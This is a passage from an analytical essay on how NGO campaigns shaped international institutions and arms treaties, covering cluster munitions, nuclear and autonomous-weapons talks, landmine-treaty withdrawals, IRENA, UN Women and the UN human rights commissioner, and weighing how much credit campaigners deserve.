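Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like landmines. Governments failed to agree on a ban within the CCW in November 2006, a few months after Israel had used the weapons heavily in southern Lebanon. Norway followed Canada's example and invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which included many veterans of the landmine campaign, supplied field evidence and lobbied. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. It took effect in 2010, after 30 ratifications.

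More than 110 states have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. The treaty's clearest result is that its members had reported destroying all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. It has had less effect on non-members. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave.

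The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, also borrowed from the landmine campaign. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, which moved the discussion away from deterrence. Supporters then took their proposal for a ban to the UN General Assembly, where nuclear-armed states could not veto the start of talks. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

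The nuclear ban treaty has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. No NATO country has joined. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The treaty has not removed any warheads. It did not create a new inspectorate, and it leaves members to choose an authority to check disarmament if a nuclear-armed state joins.

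The members have done more for people harmed by nuclear tests. At the review conference they agreed on a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with offers of help, though they put off creating a trust fund. Melissa Parke, the campaign's president, linked the conference to a new British inquiry into test veterans and a wider French compensation law. Governments can have domestic reasons for such measures, so the timing is weak evidence that the treaty changed their policy.

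### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets using sensors, without a person choosing each target. Human Rights Watch and other NGOs, several of them from the landmine campaign, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Governments began discussing these weapons in the CCW the next year but still have no treaty.

The campaign against autonomous weapons asks for a ban on some of them and legal controls on the rest. Before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to negotiate such rules within one year. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.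 About 100 of the convention's 128 members backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the *Cyprus Mail* article *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way over the last two days. Supporters proposed a binding protocol, then a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". At about 3.30 on the final morning, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions disappeared. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but news reports also say that Russia weakened the outcome.

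Governments now have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, and have not decided whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

The consensus rule also defeated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions in the CCW, but Canada and Norway each convened other talks within months. No government had done the same for autonomous weapons when the 2026 conference ended, so the rule alone does not explain the delay in banning them. In its statement *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, urged states to move the issue to another forum.

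One reason for the hesitation is that autonomous weapons are becoming more useful to armies. Rutherford thought NGOs could succeed against weapons that harmed civilians and had "dubious military utility". Retired generals could plausibly say armies did not need mines, but few would now say so about autonomous drones. Some governments have also wanted to keep the main producers in the talks, because a treaty without them would not cover most of the weapons.

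The campaigners against autonomous weapons also had less evidence. Mines had thousands of victims by 1992, but armies had hardly used autonomous weapons when the campaign was trying to prevent them in 2013. That is changing, since activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts. Autonomy is also harder to define than a mine because software can add it to many weapons, including missile defences that most governments want to keep, so a simple total ban was never likely.

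The General Assembly could get round the veto by starting talks by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations. But the military powers could again refuse to take part.

### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty, the first members to do so. They cited the threat from Russia, which all five border. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland wants to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

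Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. Canada, the UN and legal experts reject the suspension because the treaty has no provision for it. A withdrawal also cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. However, no institution can compel Ukraine to comply. Human Rights Watch says Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including some dropped from drones.

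These events suggest that the method is becoming less effective. The campaign had persuaded governments that mines were of little military use, but governments that fear an invasion have changed their minds. They could also leave the treaty easily, with six months' notice. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine also matters, because members that border a country outside the treaty face a disadvantage that distant members do not.

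The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, says the withdrawals "do not define the treaty". The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. The *Landmine Monitor* counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020, but about half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined.

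So far the withdrawals have been regional, concentrated where members feel most threatened. Most members have kept the ban, but few of them have faced a similar threat. If more governments decide they need mines, little besides public disapproval will hold them to the treaty.

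## How were agencies won by long lobbying without mass protest?

The campaigns behind the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), UN Women and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights drew no large crowds. A few advocates spent years or decades asking for a specific body and eventually found a sponsor in a government or at the top of the UN. None of the three bodies can compel a state to do anything, so governments gave up little by accepting them. For the same reason, governments can leave or merge them fairly easily.

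### Hermann Scheer's solar agency

Hermann Scheer was a Social Democratic member of the German Bundestag from 1980 until he died in 2010. He was also president of Eurosolar, an NGO that promotes renewable energy. In 1990 he put forward a Memorandum for the Establishment of an International Solar Energy Agency, according to *IRENA* (2009), an article about the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The agency traces the idea to a 1981 UN conference on renewable energy in Nairobi, and counts Eurosolar among the organisations that developed it.

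Governments did not take up the idea at the UN's 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. UN summits usually decide by consensus, and governments disagreed deeply about renewable energy. At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, the United States and oil exporters opposed a global renewable energy target, and many African governments were also wary.

In REN21's *Our Twenty-year Anniversary is a Mother and Child Reunion*, Manfred Konukiewitz, a German development official, recalls that some of his African colleagues took "renewable energy" to mean that their people would go on burning wood and dung. Others thought Europeans were dumping an unproven technology on Africa so that they could keep burning coal themselves. The summit adopted no target. Germany also could not find enough support there for an agency, according to Van de Graaf's *How IRENA is reshaping the global energy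 architecture*.

### How the idea became German policy

In 1998 a coalition of Scheer's Social Democrats and the Greens, led by Gerhard Schröder, replaced Helmut Kohl's government. Scheer's party wanted other countries to adopt the technologies that Germany was subsidising at home. After the coalition won again in autumn 2002, Scheer and a Green member of parliament, Hans-Josef Fell, got a commitment to launch IRENA into the coalition agreement, which sets out a German government's programme. Scheer had more influence over the text than an outside group would have had, because his party was helping to write it.

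Some German officials still opposed the agency. Scheer and the development minister, Heidemarie Wieczorek-Zeul, had persuaded Schröder to offer to host a conference on renewable energy, which took place in Bonn in 2004. Members of parliaments who met alongside it liked the proposed agency. Konukiewitz and his superior, Michael Hofmann, did not, partly because they thought an intergovernmental body would never criticise governments publicly. They preferred a looser network of governments, NGOs, companies and researchers.

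Just before the organisers decided, Konukiewitz asked Christopher Flavin, president of the Worldwatch Institute, an American environmental research group, to propose the network. Flavin did, and the organisers agreed to the network, which became REN21. Officials of the sponsoring government and an NGO leader had therefore steered the conference away from the agency that Eurosolar wanted. Van de Graaf calls the Bonn conference a failure, but IRENA's own history describes it as a success because its concluding resolution supported the agency. That support probably came mainly from the parliamentarians.

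Angela Merkel became chancellor in 2005 in coalition with the Social Democrats, and the coalition agreement repeated the commitment. Her government stopped seeking approval at large conferences and approached other governments one at a time, working most closely with Denmark and Spain. In a 2008 brochure, *Founding an International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)*, the German government wrote that a UN agency "does not appear as a realistic option" for the time being, because IRENA had to start work quickly. It left open the possibility that IRENA would join the UN later.

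The talks moved fast once the sponsors no longer needed every government's consent. Sixty states sent representatives to Berlin in April 2008, and 51 met in Madrid in October and agreed on a draft statute. IRENA's *Founding Conference* records that 125 delegations came to Bonn on 26 January 2009 and that 75 states signed. The statute needed only 25 ratifications and took effect in July 2010. The United States, Japan, Britain, Russia, China, India and Brazil did not sign at Bonn, though most joined later.

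### Why the International Energy Agency was not enough

Industrialised oil-importing countries had set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, and it had worked on renewable energy for almost thirty years. Germany, Denmark and Spain were members. Senior IEA officials tried to prevent the creation of a second agency.

Van de Graaf concludes that the German government bypassed the IEA because it regarded the agency as a lobby for fossil fuels and nuclear power. The sponsors also had practical reasons not to use the IEA, which worked mainly with rich countries, spent little on renewables and had little experience of training officials in developing countries. But he thinks they could easily have solved these problems. At about the same time, governments housed a partnership on energy efficiency at the IEA's headquarters and gave it a much wider membership than the IEA itself.

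The IEA's forecasts gave its critics some evidence. In 1998 it predicted that the world would have 47.7 gigawatts of wind power by 2020, but the industry reached that level in 2004. In 2002 it raised the forecast to 104 gigawatts, which the industry passed in 2008. The Energy Watch Group, a network of politicians and scientists based in Germany, publicised these errors only in 2009, too late to explain the decision to found IRENA. But Scheer had accused the IEA of exaggerating the world's need for nuclear and fossil energy. IRENA's sponsors also had strong renewable energy industries, which stood to gain from an agency that promoted their products.

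In September 2008, a month before the Madrid conference, the IEA turned its renewable energy unit into a larger division. Van de Graaf sees this as a response to IRENA. The timing fits, though renewable energy was also growing quickly enough to justify the change. In 2012 the two agencies agreed to cooperate.

### What Scheer won and lost

Neither Scheer nor the German government controlled the new agency for long. In June 2009 the signatories chose Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates, as its headquarters instead of Bonn or Vienna. The Emirates, a major oil exporter, had offered $136 million over six years, and Germany about $11 million. Scheer had hoped to be the first director-general, but his government did not nominate him because it feared this would hurt Bonn's bid. The job went to a French official, Hélène Pelosse, who resigned in October 2010 after disputes with the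 Emirates and other members. By June 2010 members had paid only about $5 million of a $14 million budget, and the Emirates supplied much of the missing money.

Scheer died the same month. Ten days later the IRENA Preparatory Commission (2010), made up of the states that had signed the statute, credited him with more than 20 years of lobbying and named him a founding father. Memorial resolutions tend to be generous, but the dates of the 1990 memorandum and the 2002 coalition agreement support this one. Without Scheer, Germany might have settled for REN21, which its development officials preferred. It is less clear how much Eurosolar could have achieved if Scheer, its president, had not sat in parliament.

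### Women's organisations and the UN reform panel

By 2005 the UN had four small units working on women's issues. UNIFEM, a development fund, paid for projects, and INSTRAW did research and training. The Division for the Advancement of Women supported intergovernmental meetings, and OSAGI, the office of a special adviser, coordinated policy within the UN. Governments had complained about this fragmentation since a UN women's conference in 1985. The General Assembly considered merging UNIFEM and INSTRAW in the mid-1990s but took no action.

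Women's groups lobbied for reform after 2000, but Kofi Annan's early plans for reforming the UN left these units out. In 2006 he appointed a panel on the coherence of the UN's work and asked it to consider how the organisation could better address gender equality. *The creation of UN Women* (Charlesworth and Chinkin, 2013) attributes this request to considerable pressure from the international women's movement. Charlesworth and Chinkin are legal scholars with no evident part in the campaign, so their account supports the campaigners' claim that they put women on the panel's agenda.

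Rutgers University's Center for Women's Global Leadership and the Women's Environment and Development Organization sent the panel a paper endorsed by about 50 NGOs. They asked for an independent body with enough money and a presence in every country, led by an Under-Secretary-General, a rank just below the Secretary-General. In November 2006 the panel recommended merging three of the four units under an official of that rank. It left out INSTRAW, based in the Dominican Republic, because of pressure to keep a UN body in the region. The recommendation closely matched the request, though UN officials had discussed a merger long before.

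Some governments then refused to approve the new body until they had agreed on the panel's other recommendations, including changes to UN finances. The Gender Equality Architecture Reform (GEAR) campaign, launched in 2008, tried to break this deadlock. According to Bahá’í International Community's *From thought to action* (2010), written by one of the campaign's organisers, it included more than 275 organisations in 50 countries. They wrote to governments, met diplomats in New York and organised national networks. In June 2010 they gave the Assembly's president a petition with 34,555 signatures. The petition was small for a worldwide campaign and arrived when the negotiators had nearly finished.

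Meanwhile UN officials had drawn up four options, from leaving everything as it was to creating a merged body that would both support policy and run programmes. By 2009 governments found the merged body the most acceptable. In January 2010 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon published a detailed plan, which the Assembly largely followed in July. The campaign got the body it wanted but not the money or the formal role for NGOs:

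| What campaigners asked for | What they got |
|---|---|
| One body for both policy and programmes | UN Women, which merged all four units |
| A head with the rank of Under-Secretary-General | Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, at that rank |
| At least $1 billion a year | A recommendation from the Secretary-General of half that amount |
| Stable and predictable funding | Regular UN money for policy work, but voluntary contributions for programmes |
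| Formal participation for civil society on the board | A board of 41 governments, with only vague references to consulting NGOs |

By July 2010 the campaign had softened its budget demand. In a statement, WEDO called for funding "aimed at reaching $1 billion within a few years". Fourteen years later, in 2024, UN Women spent $669 million (Cullinan 2026, *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues*), still short of that target.

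Charlesworth and Chinkin also criticise the terms of the founding resolution. Governments placed UN Women in the second half of a text about coordinating offices, calendars and budgets, and did not mention the 1979 treaty on discrimination against women, the main legal basis for women's rights. This made UN Women look like an administrative reform, which probably helped governments that disagreed about women's rights to agree on it.

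### The High Commissioner for Human Rights

Advocates of a UN human rights official had already found that even a specific proposal could wait years for a decision. In 1951 Uruguay suggested a UN attorney-general for human rights, an idea it took from a Jewish NGO. Jacob Blaustein, one of the consultants at San Francisco in 1945, called for a High Commissioner in a 1963 lecture, and Costa Rica formally proposed one in 1965. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries feared that the official would interfere in their affairs, and the General Assembly repeatedly put off a decision.

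The end of the Cold War removed much of this opposition, and the UN called a World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna for June 1993. In late 1992 Amnesty International published a plan for a special commissioner who could respond quickly to serious abuses without waiting for governments to agree. Amnesty lobbied for the plan at the preparatory meetings, and many other NGOs backed it. The new Clinton administration also supported a High Commissioner, while China and several other Asian governments resisted.

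The governments at Vienna asked the General Assembly to consider, as a priority, creating the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights. José Ayala Lasso, the Ecuadorian ambassador who became the first High Commissioner, led the negotiations in New York, and the Assembly created the post without a vote on 20 December 1993. To win over the doubters, governments included the right to development in the mandate and required the High Commissioner to respect states' sovereignty. The High Commissioner can publicly criticise a government but usually needs its permission to send investigators.

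Amnesty revived an existing idea at a good moment. The Vienna conference gave governments a deadline and an audience, but without a campaign they could have postponed the matter again.

### What the three campaigns had in common

In all three cases campaigners asked governments for a specific body with a defined job, rather than for general action on energy or rights. This gave sympathetic officials something they could put into a coalition agreement or a draft resolution. But a precise proposal was not enough, since governments ignored Scheer's proposal for twelve years and the High Commissioner proposal for four decades.

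The proposals advanced when someone with formal power adopted them. Scheer could do much of this himself. Two Secretaries-General sponsored UN Women, and they could write the plan but needed the Assembly to approve it. Costa Rica was an early sponsor of the proposal for a High Commissioner but could not overcome the opposition, and American support in 1993 had more influence.

Low cost and limited powers also helped. IRENA gives advice and does not set energy policy. *UNFPA-UN Women Merger Cost Benefit Analysis* (McGovern, Bencomo and Babbar, 2026) puts the cost of setting up UN Women at $18 million to $20 million or more over three years. The United States had never wanted IRENA but joined once it existed, partly because membership was a cheap way for President Barack Obama to show that he took climate change more seriously than his predecessor. Governments resisted the more expensive or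 intrusive demands, such as the billion-dollar budget, the role for NGOs on the board and an unrestricted human rights investigator.

Asking little of governments did not guarantee a quick result, since the landmine campaign won its treaty in five years and IRENA took nineteen. But it made hold-outs matter less. Germany could share its experience of wind power with Kenya whether or not China had joined, and UN Women could work in any country that invited it.

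### Their standing in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including IRENA and UN Women. The decision threatens IRENA's budget more than its existence, because the agency has about 170 members, among them China, and its founders started it without American support.

UN Women is in a weaker position. McGovern and colleagues say it lost $12 million a year in American core funding, which it could spend as it chose, as well as money for particular projects. Other governments are also cutting aid. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed merging UN Women with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health and spends more than twice as much. The proposal is part of UN80, his plan to cut costs and simplify the UN.

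The official study, UNFPA / UN Women Merger Assessment Task Team's *Strategic Merger Assessment of UNFPA and UN Women* (2026), argues that separate bodies leave the UN with too little political weight on gender equality. Campaigners made a similar case for creating UN Women, but this time more than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals have asked Guterres to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would create "one larger, more exposed target". The 2010 merger that created UN Women joined four small units that all worked on women's equality, whereas UNFPA has its own mandate and a large medical supply operation. Opponents also fear that new negotiations would let hostile governments weaken commitments they have already made.

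The size of the savings is also in dispute. The task team estimates $32 million to $38 million a year, which the merged body would have to reinvest. McGovern and colleagues think $10 million to $20 million is more realistic, and note that the only documented saving from the 2010 merger was a 12 per cent cut in New York office rent. They wrote for a coalition that opposes the merger, but the task team also describes its own figures as indicative. The two agencies' boards asked for more evidence, and the consultants EY (2026) examined alternatives. According to Cullinan, EY found that the agencies could save significant amounts by cooperating more closely without merging.

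De Grado's *La posible fusión de ONU Mujeres y UNFPA preocupa* reports that nine governments, including Spain, Brazil and Canada, have put in writing their doubts about merging UN Women with UNFPA. The General Assembly must decide. In September 2026 it approved the first UN80 merger, of two training institutions, by 132 votes to 4. Kazinform's *Первое объединение структур стартовало в ООН в рамках реформы по повышению эффективности* reported then that the Assembly had not decided on UN Women.

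The High Commissioner's office faces cuts rather than a merger. At the end of 2025 the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, said his office was about $90 million short and had lost around 300 jobs. The office depends on voluntary contributions and on the UN's regular budget, which is also shrinking. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports that the UN Secretariat, which includes the office, has cut 3,116 posts and that Guterres has proposed a smaller budget for 2027. The United States also left the UN Human Rights Council, a separate body of governments, in February 2025.

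## How much of the credit belongs to the campaigners?

Campaigners often proposed an international institution years before governments wanted it. It is harder to show that they caused governments to create it, because other explanations fit many of the same events. Powerful states may create institutions when it suits them, with or without a campaign. Officials of existing international organisations may design the new ones. Governments may also recruit civil society groups to promote a decision they have already made.

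### Powerful states

The open-door explanation best fits the IAEA, which Eisenhower proposed and governments negotiated among themselves. It also fits the main design of the United Nations and the failure of the atomic scientists' plan in 1946.

Great-power support is a poor explanation for the landmine treaty, the ICC and IRENA. The United States refused to sign the landmine treaty, voted against the Rome Statute and did not sign IRENA's statute at Bonn. Some government may have wanted each institution even when the great powers did not. Germany had a renewable energy industry to promote, and the like-minded states wanted a strong criminal court. But campaigners had sometimes created that support. No state had a comprehensive ban on anti-personnel mines when the landmine campaign started, and Rutherford calls the treaty the first ban on a weapon in widespread use.

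In *Does the Involvement of Global Civil Society Make International Decision-Making More Democratic?*, Glasius (2006) counts the existence of the International Criminal Court as civil society's first achievement, because private advocates invented the idea and kept it alive for 125 years. But governments did nothing for most of that time, which weakens the claim. Her evidence on the independent prosecutor is better. Key diplomats admitted that the like-minded states at Rome could not have won an independent prosecutor without sustained pressure from NGOs, though the prosecutors of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals also helped make the idea respectable.

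Powerful states had more influence over whom the court could try. Glasius describes this as one of very few points on which a handful of governments overrode the majority's stated preference. They settled it in secret, and the like-minded states that took part did not appeal to public opinion. The United States is still pressing for narrower powers. It presented its October 2026 sanctions as an opportunity for the court's members to negotiate a solution. Human Rights Watch calls this an ultimatum.

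### Officials of existing organisations

The political scientist Tana Johnson thinks scholars have overlooked the staff of international organisations. In *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of her book *Organizational Progeny* (2014), she argues that these officials propose new institutions, help design them and try to protect them from government control.

She drew a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations from a standard yearbook and recorded who helped design each one. States alone designed those founded before 1945. Officials of other organisations helped design about 40 per cent of those founded from 1945 to 1949, and between about 55 and 80 per cent of those founded in each later decade. Across the whole sample, they helped design 65 per cent.

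That figure covers involvement ranging from supplying information or sponsoring a conference to creating the organisation almost alone. UN agencies largely created UNAIDS, the joint programme on HIV/AIDS, and governments did little more than approve it. Staff of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, helped design the International Energy Agency because governments invited them to. States took part in some way in every case.

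In *Are states losing control to IOs?*, a review of Johnson's book, Busby (2015) reports an estimate by Johnson that states are 46 percentage points less likely to hold oversight meetings at least once a year when officials design an organisation with little or no input from states. Busby doubts that states are losing control, because they can still cut an organisation's money, take a problem elsewhere or replace its leaders. In 2011, for example, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, TB and Malaria found that recipients had diverted modest sums. Under American pressure, its board created the post of general manager to run the administration, and the executive director resigned.

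Among the campaigns for institutions, UN Women fits Johnson's account best, because UN officials wrote the plan that the General Assembly largely followed. The International Law Commission did something similar for the ICC when it widened a proposal about drug traffickers. IRENA is a counterexample, because senior officials of the International Energy Agency tried to prevent its creation. Johnson expects officials to matter less when a small group of capable governments negotiates, and on security and other questions that states care about most, which account for under 15 per cent of organisations.

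Her data cannot show how much credit campaigners deserve, because she sets NGOs aside for most of the book. But she finds that officials have more influence when they have allies, which can include NGOs. Officials and campaigners may therefore both deserve credit for the same institution, as they do for UN Women.

### Recruited campaigners

Governments sometimes want civil society to ask for what officials have already chosen. The State Department used NGOs in this way in 1944 and 1945, although some of them had already called for a new world organisation. A clearer example comes from the 2004 Bonn conference, when German officials asked an American NGO leader to propose the network they preferred to IRENA. His proposal is not evidence that NGOs influenced the decision.

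Ministers' praise for campaigners also needs to be read with care. In February 1997 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, credited much of the momentum for a mine ban to "the tremendous efforts made by NGOs" (quoted in Rutherford). He was probably right, but giving NGOs the credit also helped him. Beier (2003), in *Emailed applications are preferred*, argues that the story of a treaty born in civil society gave the ban moral authority because it made the sponsoring governments hard to accuse of hidden motives.

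In most of the cases, however, campaigners made the demand first, as with landmines and IRENA, and governments then used their campaigns. Adriaan Bos, who chaired the preparatory talks on the ICC, said he was delighted that the Coalition had brought NGO interests together, because he could not consult every group separately.

### Campaigns that have not won

Historians write mostly about campaigns that succeeded, which creates selection bias. Even if every successful campaign had a broad coalition, a precise proposal and a friendly government, these may not have caused the success, because they may be just as common among campaigns that failed. Johnson's random sample avoids part of the problem, but it leaves out the institutions that governments never created.

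One of these is a parliamentary assembly at the UN, which would give members of parliament, or directly elected representatives, a say alongside governments. Supporters have discussed the idea since the 1940s, and an international campaign for it began in 2007. More than 1,500 current and former members of parliament have signed the campaign's appeal, and the European Parliament has endorsed the idea more than once. The General Assembly could create such a body by resolution, as it did UN Women, but it has not.

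The campaign for an International Anti-Corruption Court looks even more like the one for the ICC. The proposed court would prosecute corrupt leaders and their accomplices and recover stolen money. Its leading advocates are Mark Wolf, an American judge, and Richard Goldstone, the first chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. More than 300 prominent people have endorsed a declaration supporting it, according to The New Institute, a Hamburg research centre that hosted meetings on the draft treaty. The campaign also has some sympathy from governments. The Dutch ambassador to Britain hosted a working session, according to a newsletter from Integrity Initiatives International, the NGO behind the proposal.

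After more than a decade, the campaigners for an International Anti-Corruption Court have a draft text, but negotiations have not begun. Susan Lamb, one of the drafters, wrote in a policy brief for TOAEP, a legal publisher, that more than 70 experts discussed a first draft in 2024. The organisers sent a revised version to some states and NGOs in June 2025. That November they launched a coalition of supporting groups, which unites hundreds of organisations according to Kongres Magazine's *III Europe takes a step towards an International Anti-Corruption Court* (2025). The ICC's campaigners had an easier start, because the General Assembly had already set up a committee on the court when their Coalition first met.

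The anti-corruption court would also place heavy demands on governments. It could try companies as well as people, and member states would have to enforce its orders to freeze or return property. Lamb accepts that many states associated with large-scale corruption are unlikely to join. Campaigners answer that stolen money passes through many countries, and that the court could act once the money reached a member state (Guarguaglini, *III Europe takes next step towards a global Anti-Corruption Court*).

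Neither campaign has necessarily failed, since IRENA and the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights also came only after long delays. But both show that campaigners can have a precise proposal and prominent supporters and still not get governments to negotiate.

### How large NGOs choose their causes

Some demands never become campaigns. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter describes how a small group called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had warned about autonomous weapons since 2004, but established NGOs almost entirely ignored it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign.

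Carpenter finds that in disarmament, other NGOs tend to follow once the International Committee of the Red Cross or Human Rights Watch commits to an issue, and hold back if neither does. She calls this agenda vetting. Clifford Bob found something similar in human rights, where a few organisations control most of the staff, money and political access.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, think these accounts exaggerate the power of the largest NGOs. They compared six disarmament campaigns using interviews, links between websites and records of people's careers. The same few professionals repeatedly held central positions as they moved between organisations. NGOs tended to choose weapons that suited their existing expertise. They launched campaigns when staff and money became available, or when they wanted to be first on a new subject. According to the usual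 theories, autonomous weapons were an unpromising target in 2013, partly because no government was sponsoring a ban.

The career evidence explains well why similar groups keep campaigning together, but it is weaker evidence of their motives, since someone may spend a career on disarmament out of conviction as well as ambition. Both accounts suggest that a cause can lack a campaign because the right organisations were busy or uninterested, even if governments might have listened.

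### Whom do the campaigners represent?

In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines* (2000), the American law professor Kenneth Anderson disputes the popular view that NGOs deserve credit for making international law more democratic by helping to write the landmine treaty. He sees the treaty as a step in the growth of international elites at the expense of democracy, which he thinks can only be local. Nobody elected the NGOs, and most have no direct connection to large numbers of people.

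Anderson also thinks NGOs and the UN give each other a false legitimacy. The UN can present NGOs as the voice of the world's peoples, and NGOs gain a status they could not claim as experts or pressure groups. In Opinio Juris' *Conceptualizing Accountability in International Law and Institutions* (2011), he wrote that NGOs cannot give the UN the legitimacy it craves because they lack it themselves.

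Beier offers some evidence for the charge of elitism. In late 2000 the landmine campaign advertised two paid jobs that required a university degree, strong English and good computer skills, and preferred applications by email. Few people in many of the most heavily mined areas could have applied. Beier accepts that NGOs were pivotal to the treaty, but doubts that they amounted to a *global* civil society.

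Glasius concedes that NGOs do not represent the world's people. Amnesty International had about 1.8 million members when she wrote, compared with 148 million in the main international group of trade unions, and many of the groups at Rome spoke only for themselves. But she points out that governments are also imperfect representatives, because people elect them mainly to govern at home. The ICC was not a major issue in any national election. She thinks NGOs should have a voice but no vote. In her view, their reports and counts of states' positions made the Rome talks more open and equal.

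Some of Glasius's findings support Anderson's case. The Coalition held little internal debate and tended to give officials a single civil society view. Conservative opponents of the court were largely absent from Rome, although the later American campaign against it showed that their opinions mattered. Glasius thinks the UN should seek out such groups.

Pearson would rather study what NGOs contribute than argue about what their role should be, but this leaves Anderson's question open. A better reply is that, under the rules for making treaties, campaigners could not vote at Rome or Oslo, and each government decided for itself whether to join, often with its parliament's approval. Anderson's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that NGOs speak for the world than against the treaties they promoted. The objection also means that a demand from hundreds of NGOs does not prove wide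 public demand.

### Sorting the cases

The evidence supports different kinds of credit in different cases, and some cases belong in more than one row:

| Campaigners' role | Where the evidence supports it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Originated the idea | Geneva Convention of 1864, ICC, landmine treaty, IRENA, High Commissioner for Human Rights | Governments could ignore an idea for decades |
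| Sped up the decision | League of Nations refugee commissioner, landmine treaty, UN Women, High Commissioner, ratification of the Rome Statute | Governments or UN officials also had their own reasons to act |
| Shaped the terms | The UN Charter's clauses on a human rights commission and on consulting NGOs, the ICC prosecutor's powers | Campaigners needed a government to argue for their wording |
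| Mattered little | IAEA, UN Security Council, text of the League's Covenant | Campaigners had sometimes prepared public opinion |

The case for crediting campaigners is strongest with the landmine campaign, because the weaker 1996 protocol offers a good comparison. IRENA is the hardest to judge, because the answer depends on whether Scheer counts as a campaigner or a politician.

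## When do governments commit to what a campaign asks?

Governments commit most readily when a campaign's request requires little sacrifice, fits the country's self-image, and needs approval from few people who might refuse. The American political scientist Joshua Busby developed this explanation in the most detail, using evidence from rich democracies. Other theories deal with how campaigners bring foreign pressure on a government, why many governments sometimes join within a short time, and why a demand can succeed after years of failure.

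### Pressure from abroad

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's book *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) describes networks of activists in several countries who share a cause and exchange information. Its best-known idea is the boomerang. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* explains that local activists whose own government blocks their demand turn to international NGOs, which then persuade foreign governments or international organisations to press that government.

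The boomerang works only if some outside government has influence over the one that refuses. Outside governments often have influence over a poor country that depends on aid, but rarely over a great power. Allied governments and NGOs failed to bring the United States into the landmine treaty or the International Criminal Court.

Campaigns for new institutions also tend to start at the international level. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international NGOs that respond to an obstacle in international talks by starting a campaign through local groups. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court did something similar in Senegal in 1998, where lawyers and activists helped build African support before the Rome conference.

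### The tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), explain why governments may commit in quick succession. They think successful norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, pass through three stages. First, committed individuals and groups persuade a few governments, which usually act for domestic reasons. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow, even without much pressure at home, because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. Eventually people take the norm for granted.

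"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" puts the tipping point between a norm's early stage and the rush to adopt it at roughly a third of all states. That third must include the "critical states", those the norm cannot do without. The paper's clearest example is the landmine ban, which about 60 governments supported in May 1997 and 122 signed that December.

The International Criminal Court fits the idea of a tipping point less well. About 60 states, nearly a third of the total, ratified its statute in just over three years, but only about 40 more did so in the next five, so joining slowed down after the supposed tipping point. Still, *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons 2009) points out that more than half of the world's states had joined by early 2007. The paper also suggests a different motive for some members. Governments with recent civil wars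 and weak courts may have joined to constrain themselves, so that their opponents would believe their promises to stop committing atrocities.

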